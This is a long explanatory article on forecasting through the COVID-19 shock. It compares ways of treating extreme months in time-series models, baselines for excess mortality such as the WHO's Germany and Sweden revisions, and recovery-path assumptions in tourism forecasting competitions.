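Some forecasting software cannot handle missing values, so forecasters can instead replace the extreme figures with estimates of what would have happened without the shock. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar replaced 32 months of visitor numbers with the average for the same calendar month in the three years before March 2020. The forecasts were similar to those made with the months marked as missing, but the intervals were even narrower because the model treated the estimates as real observations.

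Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar also averaged the forecasts from all these strategies with those from two highly adaptive models. The averages for 2021 and 2022 were particularly poor, partly because some of the forecasts were for a world without the pandemic and others were for the actual figures. For the pedestrian data, they averaged only the forecasts from the adaptive model and the lockdown dummy, and the results were relatively good. They judged the results from charts and gave no accuracy scores. They argue that scores alone can't determine which strategy to use, since several of them aren't designed to forecast the disruption itself.

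A forecaster can also keep the extreme months but give them a weight between 0 and 1. In the running example, the equation for the month after the crash lowers ρ to 0.56 at full weight, 0.66 at a weight of one half, and 0.77 at one tenth. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar consider weighting a good compromise, but had never used it because most forecasting software does not accept weights. UK mortality projections apply weights to whole calendar years. The weight is difficult to choose, and several of the more elaborate models below estimate it from the data.

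### Pandemic indicators as regressors

Ng objects to treating 2020 as a run of unusually large economic shocks. On this view, COVID-19 was a health event that affected the economy from outside, and its effects can be measured and subtracted. Ng regressed each monthly US series from March 2020 onwards on data about the virus:

series = constant + γ × (dummy for March 2020) + β₀ × v(t) + β₁ × v(t − 1) + … + remainder

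Here v is the logarithmic change in monthly hospitalisations, cases or deaths. The remainder, the "de-covided" series, goes into the forecasting model. Ng tried four versions, which differ in how much of March and April 2020 they attribute to the virus.

The indicator measures growth in cases rather than their number. In December 2020, the United States recorded about seven times as many cases as in April, but the economy was doing far better. The log change in cases peaked at 9.4 in March, then fell to 1.5 in April and −0.2 in May.

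After Ng removed the virus's effects, the estimated responses to ordinary economic shocks looked much as they had before 2020. Responses to a COVID-19 shock were much larger but shorter. The responses depended strongly on which version Ng used, and each regression estimated several coefficients from only ten months of pandemic data. The method also needs indicators that continue to be published, and Ng's source, the COVID Tracking Project, released its last data in March 2021.

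### Error distributions that allow for extremes

If a model assumes normally distributed errors, a 12-standard-deviation month is practically impossible, so the estimation shifts the coefficients to make it less extreme. The Student-t distribution has fatter tails and makes such months merely rare. In estimation, this reduces their weight automatically. For a single series, an error of z standard units gets a weight of

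(ν + 1) / (ν + z²)

where ν, the "degrees of freedom", sets how fat the tails are. With ν at 5, an error of 1 unit has a weight of 1, an error of 12 has a weight of 0.04, and an error of 70 has a weight of about 0.001. The forecaster does not have to say which months were abnormal.

Carriero and colleagues report that the economists Bobeica and Hartwig found some benefit from using Student-t errors in a VAR for the euro area. In *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, Hartwig used quarterly US data up to the end of 2020 and found that a model with Student-t errors fitted the pandemic better than one in which the volatility of all the series rises and falls together.

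In standard volatility models, volatility drifts from month to month, and its latest level is the best guess for every later month. A spike in April 2020 therefore keeps the forecast intervals wide for years. Carriero and colleagues add a separate volatility multiplier for each series, which equals 1 in most months. Occasionally, with a probability estimated from the data, it takes a value between 2 and 20 for a single month. The model can then treat a spike as a one-off outlier instead of a lasting rise in volatility.

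On 16 monthly US series, this model fitted the pandemic period better than the alternatives Carriero and colleagues tried, though the standard volatility model fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. The version they recommend also has Student-t errors, and it forecast modestly better than the standard model between 1975 and 2017. The comparison over those earlier years matters because a treatment designed for 2020 could easily have made forecasts worse in ordinary times.

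They also point out that even if reduced weights remove an outlier's influence on the estimate of ρ, a forecast made in that month still starts from the outlier. They therefore tried marking the outliers as missing, which changes the starting point as well. The resulting intervals could be considerably narrower.

### Pandemic priors

Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, which describes the likely values of the coefficients before the data are considered. The usual choice for a VAR is the "Minnesota prior", which pulls the forecast for each series towards no change. Cascaldi-Garcia adds a dummy for each month from March to August 2020, and a prior that pulls the dummies' coefficients towards zero with a strength set by a parameter, φ. When φ is close to 0, the dummies can absorb the extreme months completely, as if those months had been deleted. When φ is very large, the coefficients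 are held at zero and the months count in full.

Each of these months then affects the other coefficients as if it had a weight of φ² / (1 + φ²). A φ of 1 gives it half the weight of an ordinary month, and a φ of 5 gives it 96 per cent. Cascaldi-Garcia chose the φ for which the model as a whole gave the observed data the highest probability. That φ was 0.05, which gives each of these months about one four-hundredth of the weight of an ordinary month.

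In a simulation with known coefficients and shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations, the true coefficient for the series with the largest shock fell entirely outside the untreated model's range of estimates. The range included it when φ was chosen from the data, but only barely when φ was set at 0.001, which amounts to deleting the extreme months. Those months therefore contained a little useful information, at least in this simulation, where the normal relations between the series continued throughout the shock.

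The pandemic can also distort the Minnesota prior. The prior is scaled by the errors of a simple autoregression for each series, and Hartwig warns that these are not robust to extreme observations. Data from the spring of 2020 can therefore still affect the forecast through the prior, even when the forecaster discounts them in the main model.

### Scaling the volatility

Lenza and Primiceri use the fact that everyone knew when the shock began. They leave the VAR's coefficients unchanged and multiply its random errors by a factor s(t):

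y(t) = constant + effects of past values + s(t) × ε(t)

Here y(t) is the set of series being forecast, and ε(t) is a set of normally distributed errors whose variances stay constant. The factor is 1 in every month up to February 2020. In March, April and May 2020 it takes three unknown values, s₀, s₁ and s₂. After that, the excess over 1 shrinks by a constant proportion each month. The factor *j* months after March 2020 is

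s = 1 + (s₂ − 1) × r^(j − 2)

where r is the share of the excess that survives each month. If the factors were known, dividing both sides of the model by s(t) would turn it back into an ordinary VAR, in which each month has a weight of 1/s². The estimated factors of 17, 70 and 20 imply weights of 1/289, 1/4,900 and 1/400. The weight for May is the same as the one implied by Cascaldi-Garcia's φ of 0.05.

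The 2020 data provided a lot of information about the three factors but none about r, because the sample ended in May. The estimate of r came entirely from a prior with a most likely value of 0.8. With r at 0.8 and s₂ at 20, the factor is about 16 in June 2020, 5 in December and 2.3 in May 2021. Lenza and Primiceri intended to update the estimate of r with later data.

Using one factor for all the series is an approximation, as they acknowledge. Cascaldi-Garcia objects that some series were not unusually volatile. US share prices, for example, fell by 19 per cent in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008.

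### Why deletion can understate uncertainty

Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping March, April and May 2020 gave almost the same estimated responses as their full model. That makes sense if the economy's normal relations had not changed, since losing three of 378 months reduces precision very little. But dropping those months also removes all evidence that shocks have become larger, so the model's intervals for the coming months are based on errors from calm periods. If the errors in December 2020 were five times their usual size, a one-month 95 per cent interval would have covered only about 31 per cent of outcomes.

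The running example shows how far the treatments can diverge during the shock. Suppose the crash to 70 has just happened, after ten ordinary years and a month at 100. In the scaling model, the crash has a factor of 12 and the excess starts to shrink immediately, with r at 0.8.

| Treatment | Forecast for next month | 95% interval | Outcomes covered, out of 70, 76 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crash in full | 76 | 69 to 83 | 70 and 76 |
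| Delete it from the estimation only, or use an innovational dummy | 76 | 71 to 81 | 76 |
| Mark it as missing, or use an additive dummy | 100 | 94 to 106 | 100 |
| Scale the volatility | 76 | 28 to 124 | All three |

Only the scaled interval covers a lasting fall, a gradual recovery and an immediate return, but it is too wide to be much use for planning.

### Excluding the months in real time

The best evidence for deleting the shock-period data comes from Schorfheide and Song (2021), *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*. From April 2020 to August 2021 they published monthly forecasts, without judgemental adjustments, from a VAR of 11 US series estimated only on data up to January 2020. They later compared these forecasts with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

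The model's forecasts were poor in the first three months. In April it predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8 per cent in the second quarter, but GDP fell by 9.4 per cent. In May, with the April data included, the model was too pessimistic. It predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 per cent. GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level over that period, and unemployment fell below 6 per cent.

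Deleting the shock-period data had protected the coefficients, but the May forecast still started from the collapse in April, and shocks fade very slowly in this model. Re-estimating on all the data would have been worse: the median forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 would have been more than 40 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, rather than about 20 per cent.

From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. The July forecast put GDP back at its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021, while the survey median was 3 to 5 per cent lower, and the model was closer. It was too pessimistic about unemployment, which came in below its 90 per cent interval. Like the survey, it missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

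Schorfheide and Song then compared forecasts made in January and July 2021 under four treatments of the data: using all of it, ending the estimation sample in January 2020, dropping only March to June 2020, and applying Lenza and Primiceri's scaling. The median forecasts were mostly similar. The scaling model's medians were slightly more accurate for GDP in January, but its intervals were much wider than the others', unreasonably so for GDP. By then the data had some influence on r, and its estimate was too high for the extra volatility to fade quickly. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping all later data, a conclusion they repeat in the journal version (Schorfheide and Song, 2024).

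Lenza and Primiceri had moved somewhat in the same direction. Their 2020 abstract says that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says it "may underestimate" it.

The two sides were mostly talking about different dates. In mid-2020 it was reasonable to expect more large shocks, and the unemployment miss suggests that intervals based on calm periods were too narrow. By 2021 those intervals were closer to the right width. The evidence can't resolve much more of the disagreement, because all 17 monthly forecasts cover the same recovery and Schorfheide and Song judged them from charts. An interval that looks too wide after a smooth recovery might have looked sensible after a worse one.

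### When the treatments agree

Treatments that reduce the extreme months to a tiny fraction of their normal weight give almost the same coefficients as deleting those months. Cascaldi-Garcia compared pandemic priors, the scaling model and deletion of March to June 2020 on the same data. All three gave very similar responses to a financial shock, and these were quite different from the untreated model's. With decades of earlier data, it makes little difference whether April 2020 gets no weight or 1/4,900 of its normal weight.

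Different treatments of the shock-period data produce forecasts that agree only once the series has moved away from its extreme values and shocks are back to their usual size. Until then, the forecasts depend on what each treatment assumes about the future.

| Treatment | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|
| Marking as missing | The old pattern resumes, with errors of the old size |
| Innovational dummy for each month | The series recovers at its pre-shock speed |
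| Additive dummy for each month | The series returns to its old course at once |
| One dummy for the whole period | The forecaster knows when the disruption will end |
| Replacement by estimates | The old pattern resumes, and the estimates are as reliable as data |
| Fractional weights | The shock months are partly informative about later ones, to a degree the forecaster can judge |
| Pandemic indicators | The course of the virus is predictable, and its economic effect stays the same |
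| Student-t errors | Extreme months keep occurring at random, at a constant rate |
| Volatility with random outliers | Some jumps in volatility last and others are over within a month |
| Pandemic priors | Normal relations and normal errors resume after the last dummy |
| Scaled volatility | Volatility falls back at a steady rate, in all series together |

Most of these treatments also need an end date for the shock period, and the researchers chose very different ones. Schorfheide and Song dropped four months of US data, and Cascaldi-Garcia discounted six. Boug and colleagues corrected nine quarters of Norwegian consumption, and Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar set aside 32 months of Australian visitor numbers. All of them chose after seeing at least part of the recovery, but a forecaster in the middle of a shock also has to predict when it will end.

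## What counts as normal: choosing the reference value

Forecasters measure loss and recovery after a shock against a reference value, the level they treat as normal. They also need this value to date the end of the shock, which is when the series returns to normal. The same figure can count as a full recovery or a large shortfall, depending on which reference value they choose.

### The main reference values

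Suppose a series grew by 4 per cent a year until it reached 100 in 2019, then fell to 40 in 2020 and returned to 100 in 2024. A similar series in a region that escaped the shock grew by 3 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024.

| Reference value | Definition | Value in the example | 2024 figure as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pre-shock year | The 2019 figure | 100 | 100% |
| Multi-year average | The mean of 2015 to 2019 | 92.6 | 108% |
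| Projected trend | The 2019 figure plus five more years of 4 per cent growth | 121.7 | 82% |
| External benchmark | The 2019 figure plus the growth of the unaffected region | 115.9 | 86% |
| Low point of the shock | The 2020 figure | 40 | 250% |

The 2019 figure is easy to check, but anything unusual about that year affects every comparison. An average over several years smooths out unusual ones. In a growing series, though, the average is close to the level in the middle of the period, here roughly that of 2017, so the series passes the average well before it has fully recovered.

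The projected trend is a no-shock baseline, so it includes the growth that the shock prevented. It is also a forecast, and its error grows every year. If the true trend growth rate were 3 per cent a year, the 2024 figure would be 86 per cent of trend; if it were 5 per cent, the figure would be 78 per cent.

An external benchmark avoids extrapolation, but it requires a region that the shock did not reach, even through trade or travel, and whose outcomes used to rise and fall with those of the affected region. Such a region may exist after an earthquake, but there were almost none in 2020.

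A reference value from within the shock, such as the low point or the first month after a border reopens, shows how fast a series is rebounding but not how much of the loss remains. A deeper fall also makes the rebound look more impressive.

The right reference value depends on the question. An airport that wants to know when its existing terminal will be full again needs the 2019 level, while a finance ministry adding up lost income needs something like the pre-pandemic trend in output. Forecasters also have to state which reference they are using, because with 2019 set to 100, a forecast of "90 per cent recovery by 2024" means 90 if the reference is 2019 and about 110 if it is the trend. *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery* states its reference, forecasting Chinese arrivals in mid-2024 at an average of 80 per cent of their July 2019 level.

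### Base effects

Year-on-year growth uses the same month of the previous year as its reference value, so twelve months after a crash it measures growth from the crash itself. If US airlines had carried 45 million passengers in April 2021, after the 3.0 million of April 2020, traffic would have grown by 1,400 per cent and still been 41 per cent below its April 2019 level of 76.1 million. Averaging over the two years from April 2019 gives a more sensible figure, a fall of 23 per cent a year.

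The same thing happens on a smaller scale with prices. Suppose a price index normally rises by 2 per cent a year. It is at 100 in May 2019, stays at 100 through the slump to May 2020, and is back on its old path at 104 in May 2021. Annual inflation is then 0 per cent in the first year and 4 per cent in the second, although prices have risen by an average of 2 per cent a year. If that continues, inflation will be back at 2 per cent in May 2022. Forecasters can predict this kind of swing a year ahead because the low base is already in the data.

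Base effects also distort models that use year-on-year growth as their input. A series that drops from 100 to 30 for one month and then returns to 100 has one extreme value in levels but two in year-on-year growth, −70 per cent in the month of the crash and +233 per cent a year later. A forecaster who discounts only the crash month leaves the larger distortion in the data.

### Keeping the shock out of the seasonal factors

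Seasonal adjustment also depends on a reference value for what is normal at each time of year. In the common multiplicative form, an agency estimates a factor for each month and divides the raw figure by it. A factor of 1.1 for July means the July figure is usually 10 per cent above the underlying level.

Suppose April normally has a seasonal factor of 1, and April 2020 is at 30 per cent of the underlying level. If the agency averaged April 2020 with four normal Aprils, the factor would fall to 0.86. A raw figure of 80 in April 2021, against a normal level of 100, would then become 93 after adjustment, and most of the remaining shortfall would disappear from the published series. Real seasonal adjustment programs use more elaborate averages, but an untreated crash biases them in the same direction.

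Agencies prevented this in three steps. They first fitted a time-series model with a dummy variable for each crisis month and subtracted the estimated effects. They then estimated the seasonal factors from the cleaned series. Finally, they divided the original figures by those factors, so that the collapse stayed in the published data but did not affect the seasonal pattern. In March 2020, Eurostat advised modelling the first crisis figures as outliers for this purpose.

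Multiplicative seasonal factors also overcorrect when a series rises to many times its usual level. With a factor of 0.8, a raw figure of 200,000 new unemployment claims becomes 250,000, a correction of 50,000. At a million claims the correction is 250,000, even though the extra layoffs have nothing to do with the season. An additive correction would stay at 50,000. The US Department of Labor switched its weekly claims figures to additive factors in September 2020.

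One drawback of the dummy variables is that they also absorb early evidence of a lasting seasonal change, such as a shift in holidays from August to October.

### Expected deaths

Excess deaths are the hardest case because they equal the deaths that occurred minus the reference value, which is the number of deaths expected without the pandemic. Countries with good registration can count the deaths that occurred, but expected deaths always have to be estimated.

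The simplest estimate of expected deaths is the average for the same week or month of 2015 to 2019. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a trend instead:

deaths in week *t* of year Y = α(t) + β × Y + noise

Each week of the year has its own α, which captures the seasons, and β is the yearly change. The five-year average describes the middle year, 2017, so for 2020 it differs from the trend by three times β. In the United States, weekly deaths were rising by 773 a year. Assuming that trend would have continued, the average was about 2,300 deaths a week too low, which adds some 120,000 spurious excess deaths over the year. In Russia, monthly deaths were falling by 2,346 a year, so the average was about 7,000 a month too high and hid some 84,000 excess deaths.

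Part of the trend comes from population growth and ageing. Demographers remove this part with an age-standardised death rate, the rate a population would have if its age mix matched a fixed standard. In many countries the standardised rate was falling before 2020 while the crude rate, deaths divided by population, was rising. An average of past years can therefore make excess mortality look too high on the crude rate and too low on the standardised rate.

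In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) measured how much these choices matter by estimating excess mortality in 2020 for 26 countries in 16 ways. They varied the death rates (crude or standardised), the method (an average or one of three methods with a linear trend), the reference period (three options) and the data (weekly or monthly). With standardised rates, the average gave the lowest excess in every country. The difference from the trend methods ranged from 26 deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand to about 130 in Lithuania, which moved from 11th to first in the ranking by excess mortality when a trend replaced the average. Changing the reference period shifted the estimates by up to 55 deaths per 100,000, and switching between weekly and monthly data shifted them by no more than about 3.5.

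The three trend methods agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because all of them assume that the trend of the previous few years would have continued. The choice of years matters for the same reason. Europe had a severe influenza epidemic in 2015, so a trend fitted from that year onward starts high and slopes down too steeply.

### Germany and Sweden

The World Health Organization (WHO) published estimates of excess deaths for every country in May 2022, and those for Germany and Sweden soon drew criticism. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and what went wrong. For countries with monthly data, the logarithm of expected deaths was the sum of a seasonal curve and a yearly trend, usually fitted to 2015–2019. The trend was a spline, a curve that can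 bend to follow the data.

The WHO also scales up death counts that it considers incomplete. For Germany, it had scaled up the counts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 but not 2019, so deaths seemed to dip in the last year before the pandemic. The spline followed the dip and continued downwards, which made expected deaths too low and estimated excess deaths too high.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose true deaths in five successive years are 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. A straight line through these figures predicts 105 and 106 for the next two years. If an agency raises the middle three figures by 2 per cent, the series becomes 100, 103, 104, 105 and 104, and a curve that extends the final step predicts 103 and 102. If 110 people actually die in each of those years, the total excess is 9 using the straight line through the true figures and 15 using the curve through the raised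 ones.

Knutson and colleagues redid the estimate for Germany using the unadjusted counts and a straight-line trend. For Sweden, the WHO had scaled up the low 2019 count and applied the same scaling to 2020 and 2021. Knutson and colleagues decided this scaling was unnecessary, so they also redid Sweden's estimate with unadjusted counts and a straight-line trend.

| Country | Original excess deaths, 2020–2021 (95% interval) | Revised excess deaths (95% interval) | Change |
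|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 195,000 (161,000 to 229,000) | 122,000 (101,000 to 143,000) | −37% |
| Sweden | 11,300 (9,900 to 12,700) | 13,400 (11,700 to 15,200) | +19% |

According to the University of Washington, where some of the team worked, Germany's excess death rate was higher than the United Kingdom's and Spain's before the revision and lower afterwards. The global estimate of 14.9 million did not change.

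With the unadjusted counts, the spline and the straight line gave similar results in both countries, so this case does not show that splines are unsuitable. The faulty adjustment created the dip, and the spline was flexible enough to amplify it. Knutson and colleagues accept that a spline can be sensitive to the last year before the pandemic, which is a serious weakness when the series covers only five years.

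Germany's two intervals do not overlap. Each covers the uncertainty about the curve if the counts and the type of curve are right, so neither reflects possible errors in the counts or the type of curve.

### When the population figures change

Expected deaths also depend on the size of the population, which statisticians know accurately only around a census. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, first estimated 1,040 excess deaths in New Zealand for 2020 to 2023, or 0.7 per cent of expected deaths. The 2023 census then showed that the population was 44,500 (0.9 per cent) smaller than previously estimated, with the difference concentrated at older ages. They reran the same code on the same deaths with the new population figures and got 2,849 excess deaths, or 2.0 per cent. The uncertainty interval, which had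 included zero, now ran from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent.

This small revision had a large effect because it changed the population mostly after the baseline years. If it had lowered the population by the same proportion in every year, past death rates would have risen to match, and expected deaths would have stayed about the same.

In the United Kingdom, the Continuous Mortality Investigation, a research body for actuaries, measures excess mortality against the standardised death rate of 2019. Daneel (2023) reported in *Revised population estimates imply higher excess mortality* that the body's estimate of excess deaths from March 2020 to mid-2023 rose by 19,300, to 200,100, when the 2021 census showed fewer people at pensioner ages than previously estimated. The same revision lowered UK projections of life expectancy.

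### A baseline that moves

A fixed reference period goes out of date. By 2023, an average of 2015 to 2019 described the younger population of six years earlier, and statistical offices had to decide whether the pandemic years could ever count as normal.

In February 2024, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped using five-year averages to estimate expected deaths. Its new models allow for changes in population size and age structure, according to its *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2024). The Government Actuary's Department's *Estimating excess deaths new methodology* reports that the change lowered the estimate of UK excess deaths in 2023 from about 31,400 to 10,994.

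Each month now has its own baseline, which covers five years and ends a year earlier. For January 2024, the ONS fits the model to data from February 2018 to January 2023. The one-year gap keeps a new outbreak from immediately raising the number of expected deaths. But if deaths settle at a higher level, the number of expected deaths gradually rises too, and the excess shrinks towards zero even though as many people are dying as before. The method therefore suits an office watching for new emergencies but would be misleading as a measure of the pandemic's lasting toll.

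The method was still under discussion at the end of 2024. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP216 Excess mortality options* (2024) asks an expert panel whether the ONS should extend the trend of the baseline period or carry forward the level at its end. More than 600,000 people die in the UK each year, so a 1 per cent difference between the two options would be over 6,000 deaths, more than half the excess reported for 2023.

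### A path that nobody can observe

The main objection to all no-shock baselines is that nobody can ever observe what they describe. A forecast of next year's deaths can be checked against the eventual count, but nobody can count the deaths that 2020 would have had without COVID-19. Someone who wants a high or low estimate of excess deaths can therefore choose a baseline that produces one, and no later data will refute it.

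Forecasters can test the projection method even though they cannot test the projection itself. For example, they can fit the method to 2010–2014, project 2015 and 2016, compare the result with actual deaths, and repeat this for each later start year. If projections two years ahead typically miss by 2 per cent when nothing unusual has happened, an estimated excess of 1 per cent could easily be projection error. Nepomuceno and colleagues did not run such a test, and say that one is needed to show which method is best. Forecasters can also simulate deaths from a known baseline, as Ferenci did in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* to study the German error.

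Ten years of data allow only a few overlapping trials in these tests, and one bad influenza winter can decide the ranking of methods. A method that did well in the 2010s would also fail if the trend was going to change in 2020 even without the virus.

The other reply is to publish several baselines. Plank and colleagues gave results for seven, all ending in 2019.

| Baseline years | Excess deaths in New Zealand, 2020–2023 | 95% interval |
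|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | −316 | −3,472 to 2,349 |
| 2015–2019 | 2,118 | −303 to 4,369 |
| 2014–2019 (main estimate) | 2,849 | 705 to 4,712 |
| 2013–2019 | 1,168 | −711 to 2,889 |
| 2012–2019 | 2,532 | 894 to 4,018 |
| 2011–2019 | 4,073 | 2,603 to 5,423 |
| 2010–2019 | 3,298 | 1,925 to 4,527 |

Adding 2013 to the main baseline cuts the estimate by more than half, and the shortest baseline makes it slightly negative. Whether New Zealand had any excess deaths therefore depends partly on the baseline. But many comparable countries had an excess of close to 10 per cent, which in New Zealand would have been about 14,000 deaths, and none of the seven baselines produces an estimate close to that. One expert made a similar point about the WHO figures to the Science Media Center Germany, saying that the higher excess in Eastern Europe appears in every plausible model, but a small gap between Denmark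 and Sweden may not.

The baseline matters less when the shock is large. The WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts global deaths in 2021 at 17.9 per cent above the expected number. If the expected number were 1 per cent higher, the global excess would fall only slightly, but New Zealand's would halve.

Some baselines are more credible than others, however many are published. *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* covers 33 countries and uses all 66 possible runs of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019 as baselines. Averaged over all 66, estimated excess deaths in 2020–2021 were 4.6 percentage points lower than with the 2017–2019 baseline. That average gives a baseline of 2009 alone as much weight as the 2017–2019 one, although a baseline eleven years out of date would probably do badly in any test on pre-shock data.

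## Recovery assumptions: how far, how fast and by what path

Once forecasters have chosen a reference value, they still have to decide how much of it the series will regain, how quickly, and along what path. A forecast of "85 per cent by next summer" leaves most of this open, because it could describe a fast recovery that is nearly over or a slow one with some way to go. A short formula keeps the end level and the speed apart:

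share of baseline after *t* months = r − (r − s) × 2^(−t/h)

Here s is the share at the start of the recovery, r is the end level, and h is the half-life, the number of months it takes for the remaining gap to the end level to halve. Suppose a series starts at 40 per cent of its no-shock baseline, so s is 0.40, and a forecaster expects a full recovery with a half-life of six months. The gap is 60 percentage points at the start, 30 after six months, 15 after a year and 7.5 after 18 months. The recovery ratio for any date is the share the formula gives for that date, and it approaches r in the long run.

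The autoregressions in earlier sections also imply a half-life. If 80% of the gap carries over from one month to the next, the gap halves in 3.1 months. If 95% carries over, it takes 13.5 months. Those models estimate the speed of recovery from past data and assume a return to the estimated mean, whereas here the forecaster chooses both the speed and the level to which the series returns. UK mortality projections now use a half-life in the same way.

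### Why early data cannot settle the end level

Very different assumptions can fit the first months of a recovery equally well. The table compares two recoveries that start at 40 per cent, one a full recovery with a half-life of six months and the other a recovery to only 85 per cent with a half-life of 3.8 months.

| Month | Full recovery, half-life 6 months | 85% recovery, half-life 3.8 months |
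|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 58% | 59% |
| 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 79% | 76% |
| 12 | 85% | 80% |
| 18 | 93% | 83% |
| 24 | 96% | 84% |

Until month 6, the two paths are never more than 1.4 points apart. If the monthly figures have random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the forecaster initially considers the two paths equally likely, six months of data will typically raise the probability of the true path to only 62 per cent. After twelve months, it will typically be above 99 per cent. A real forecaster has to consider many more paths, so identifying the true one takes longer.

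Calculating the end level directly from early figures is no better. Under the formula, each quarter's gain is a fixed fraction of the previous quarter's. On the full-recovery path, the series gains 17.6 points in the first quarter and 12.4 in the second. Gains that keep shrinking at that rate add another 30 points, so the series ends at 100 per cent. If the figure for month 3 is 1.4 points too high, the same calculation gives an end level of 85 per cent, and if it is 1.4 points too low, about 150 per cent.

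An error in the no-shock baseline also looks the same as a recovery to a different end level. If the baseline is 15 per cent too high, a series that recovers completely will seem to level off at 87 per cent of normal.

### When each assumption matters

The table shows how many points a forecast misses by when one assumption is wrong. The forecaster assumes a start at 40 per cent and a full recovery that begins at once, with a half-life of six months.

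| Mistake | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share wrong by 10 points | 8.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| End level wrong by 10 points | 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Half-life is really 9 months | 2.1 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| Recovery really begins 6 months later | 6.5 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 3.8 |

Forecasters should therefore put the most effort into estimating the current level when planning for next month, and the end level when planning for two years ahead. An error in the half-life affects forecasts most between those two horizons.

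The start date is easy to overlook because the formula begins at month 0. Rebuilding can start within days of a hurricane. But when governments close borders, travel cannot begin to recover until the borders reopen, and the half-life is irrelevant until then. In this example, a six-month delay causes by far the largest error at month 6.

### The shape of the path

The half-life formula assumes that recovery is fastest at the beginning, which is plausible when people are free to return and only need time to do so. But if airlines first have to restore routes and embassies have to clear visa backlogs, recovery may start slowly and speed up later.

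The table shows four paths that all rise from 40 to 85 per cent of the baseline in twelve months. The half-life path is the one from the previous example. The straight line gains the same amount every month. The accelerating path is quadratic, so its total gain grows with the square of the time elapsed. The logistic path is S-shaped, with a ceiling of 100 per cent.

| Path | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Average of months 1–12 | Month 24 if continued |
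|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 58 | 70 | 79 | 85 | 69 | 96 |
| Straight line | 51 | 63 | 74 | 85 | 64 | 130 |
| Accelerating | 43 | 51 | 65 | 85 | 57 | 220 |
| Logistic | 53 | 66 | 77 | 85 | 67 | 98 |

An airline that assumed the half-life path would plan for 22 per cent more passengers over the year than one that assumed the accelerating path, even though both paths start and end the year at the same levels. The choice matters even more after the twelfth month, because the half-life and logistic curves level off by themselves, while the straight line and the accelerating curve keep rising until the forecaster caps them. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar's linear trend for the reopening of Australia also had no end level.

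### Expert scenarios in 2020

Two forecasting competitions tested assumptions of this kind on international travel. In the first, which the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced in July 2020, three teams forecast quarterly arrivals in 20 destinations up to the end of 2021. Each team projected a no-shock baseline from data up to 2019, then used its own judgement to lower that baseline for mild, medium and severe scenarios.

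Kourentzes, Saayman and colleagues (2021), in *Visitor arrivals forecasts amid COVID-19*, describe the method of the "Africa team". Forecasting every pair of the 48 countries and regions in their data separately for four quarters would have required 9,024 judgements from each analyst. They therefore sorted the countries into eight regions and asked each analyst a yes-or-no question for each pair of regions and each quarter: will there be restrictions on travel? The average of the answers, d, runs from 0 (everyone expects free travel) to 1 (everyone expects restrictions). They then multiplied the baseline by a weight:

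weight = (α^(1 − d) − 1) / (α − 1)

The value of α sets how quickly travel returns as restrictions ease. It is 10 in the severe scenario, 1 in the medium one and 0.1 in the mild one. When α is 1, the weight is 1 − d. If half the analysts expect restrictions, the forecast is 24 per cent of the baseline in the severe scenario, 50 per cent in the medium one and 76 per cent in the mild one. The team also adjusted the extremes. Data from spring 2020 suggested that arrivals under restrictions were about 0.24 per cent of normal, and the analysts estimated how far arrivals would still fall short of the baseline without restrictions. By the last quarter of 2021, they expected arrivals to average 34 per cent of their 2019 level in the severe scenario and 80 per cent in the mild one.

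Liu, Vici and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tourist Arrivals Forecasts amid COVID-19* that the "Europe team" worked from an index of each destination's exposure to the pandemic. The index multiplies a score for dependence on distant markets by a score for the strictness of travel controls up to August 2020. Using the Delphi method, the team members surveyed one another in several rounds to agree on recovery ratios for the most and least exposed destinations. They then interpolated ratios for the other 18. They forecast 2021 arrivals in Australia at 71, 42 or 12 per cent of the 2019 figure, depending on the scenario.

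The Asia and Pacific team assumed an explicit start date and length for the recovery in each scenario. *Forecasting tourism recovery amid COVID-19* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2021), a study outside the competition, similarly combined an econometric baseline with Delphi adjustments for Hong Kong.

*Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19* (Song, Li and Cai) later scored the three teams against actual arrivals in 2021. The recovery ratios in the table are averages over the 20 destinations.

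| Team | Recovery ratio, medium scenario | MASE, mild | MASE, medium | MASE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 36% | 7.47 | 4.41 | 2.51 |
| Europe | 51% | 9.10 | 6.09 | 3.35 |
| Africa | 58% | 9.68 | 6.93 | 4.29 |

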